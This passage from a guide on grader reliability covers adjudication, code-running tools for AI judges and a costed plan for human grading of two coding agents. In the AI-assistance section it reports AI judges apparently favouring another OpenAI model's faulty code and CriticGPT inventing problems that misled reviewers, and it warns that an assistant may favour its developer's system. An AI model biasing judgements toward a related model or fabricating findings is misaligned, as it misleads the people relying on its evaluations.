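The organiser should therefore calculate agreement between graders from the grades they gave before any discussion. To measure how reliable verdicts are after discussion, the organiser needs two separate panels to discuss the same work. In the NeurIPS experiments, which did this, the committees still reached opposite decisions on about a quarter of the papers.

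An adjudicator, a third person who grades only the disputed cases, can save money. With three equally accurate and independent graders, adjudication gives the same 94% accuracy as a majority vote, because a third vote matters only when the first two differ. The adjudicator grades about 26 submissions out of 100 instead of all of them. But nobody rechecks the cases where the first two graders made the same mistake. The adjudicator should also judge the work before reading the other graders' reasons, because otherwise the grader who writes more persuasively may decide the result.

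### Tools and AI assistance

Graders can judge code more accurately when they can run it. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this with AI graders on 310 hard programming problems. For each problem, the graders chose between a correct solution and a faulty one that GPT-4 had written. Without running code, they chose correctly only 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When they could run code, one grader's accuracy rose from 31% to 71% and another's from 38% to 72%.

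All the graders without tools tended to prefer the faulty solutions, so their agreement would have been misleading. They may have shared this bias because they were OpenAI models judging another OpenAI model's work. Tools didn't always help, and on simple coding tasks they reduced accuracy by up to 9%.

AI-written reviews can also help human graders. In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), contractors wrote code reviews with or without help from CriticGPT. Other contractors preferred the assisted reviews more than 60% of the time. But reviewers sometimes made mistakes after reading about problems CriticGPT had invented.

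If all the graders use the same AI assistant, they may also miss the same bugs. In an earlier example, two graders each noticed 60% of bugs, and together they missed 16%. Suppose an assistant finds 80% of bugs and both graders accept only its findings. Each grader finds more bugs than before, and they always agree, but together they miss 20%. If only one of them uses the assistant, together they miss 8%, provided the assistant's errors are independent of the other grader's.

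An organiser can get some of this benefit by having graders record a verdict before opening the AI review and then letting them revise it. The first verdicts measure human agreement, and the revisions show how much the AI assistant influences graders. An assistant made by the developer of a system under test may also favour that system.

### A grading plan for 100 code changes

Suppose a company wants to compare two coding agents that have attempted the same 50 tasks. It hires five experienced developers as graders. Each grader decides whether to merge a change, scores it from 0 to 100 and writes down the reasons. They work alone and don't know which agent wrote which change.

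The company starts with a pilot on 12 other code changes. All five graders score six of them and discuss their differences, and the company clarifies the rubric. The graders then score the remaining six independently to see whether the new wording helped. Twelve changes are too few to estimate kappa precisely, but enough to reveal a criterion that the graders all interpret differently.

For the main comparison, the company randomly assigns ten tasks to each grader. The grader scores both agents' attempts at each task, in random order and with other work between them, so the grader's severity affects both agents equally. For 20 of the tasks, a second grader also scores both attempts. The company arranges these so that each of the ten possible pairs of graders shares two tasks, which lets it compare all the graders' severity.

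The company also hides ten control changes in each grader's queue. Five have planted bugs that a test confirms, and the other five are sound as far as two other developers can tell. At least two weeks later, each grader scores four of the earlier changes again.

| Step | Grades | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot: 12 changes, five graders | 60 | The rubric and how the pilot changed it |
| Main grading: 100 changes, one grader each | 100 | Each agent's pass rate and mean score, and the difference with its confidence interval |
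| Second grades for 40 changes | 40 | The table of matching and conflicting verdicts, kappa with its interval, and the variance components of the scores |
| Controls: ten changes, five graders | 50 | The share of faulty changes rejected and the share of sound ones rejected |
| Regrading: four changes per grader | 20 | How often graders repeated their verdicts, and the typical change in score |

If each grade takes half an hour and graders earn $60 an hour, the 270 grades cost $8,100. Grading each change once, with no checks, would cost $3,000.

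The checks still use small samples. If the 40 double-graded changes had the same 85% agreement and kappa of 0.70 as the mixed batch in the section on kappa, the 95% confidence interval for kappa would run from about 0.48 to 0.92. Five planted bugs can reveal a grader who misses nearly everything, but they are too few to correct the pass rates precisely. With 50 changes per agent and pass rates near 50%, the difference between the agents' pass rates has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, or somewhat less if the agents tend to succeed on the same tasks. A company that expects a smaller difference should spend any additional money on more tasks.

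The company should decide before the main grading how to handle disputed changes. It could simply use the first grader's verdict for the pass rates and the second grades only for measuring agreement, so that every change counts in the same way. It should also publish the difference between the agents separately for each grader, because one person's strong preference could produce an average lead. The report should state the graders' experience, pay, time per change and use of AI tools. If the company also releases every grade with an anonymous code for each grader, readers can calculate any figure the report left out.
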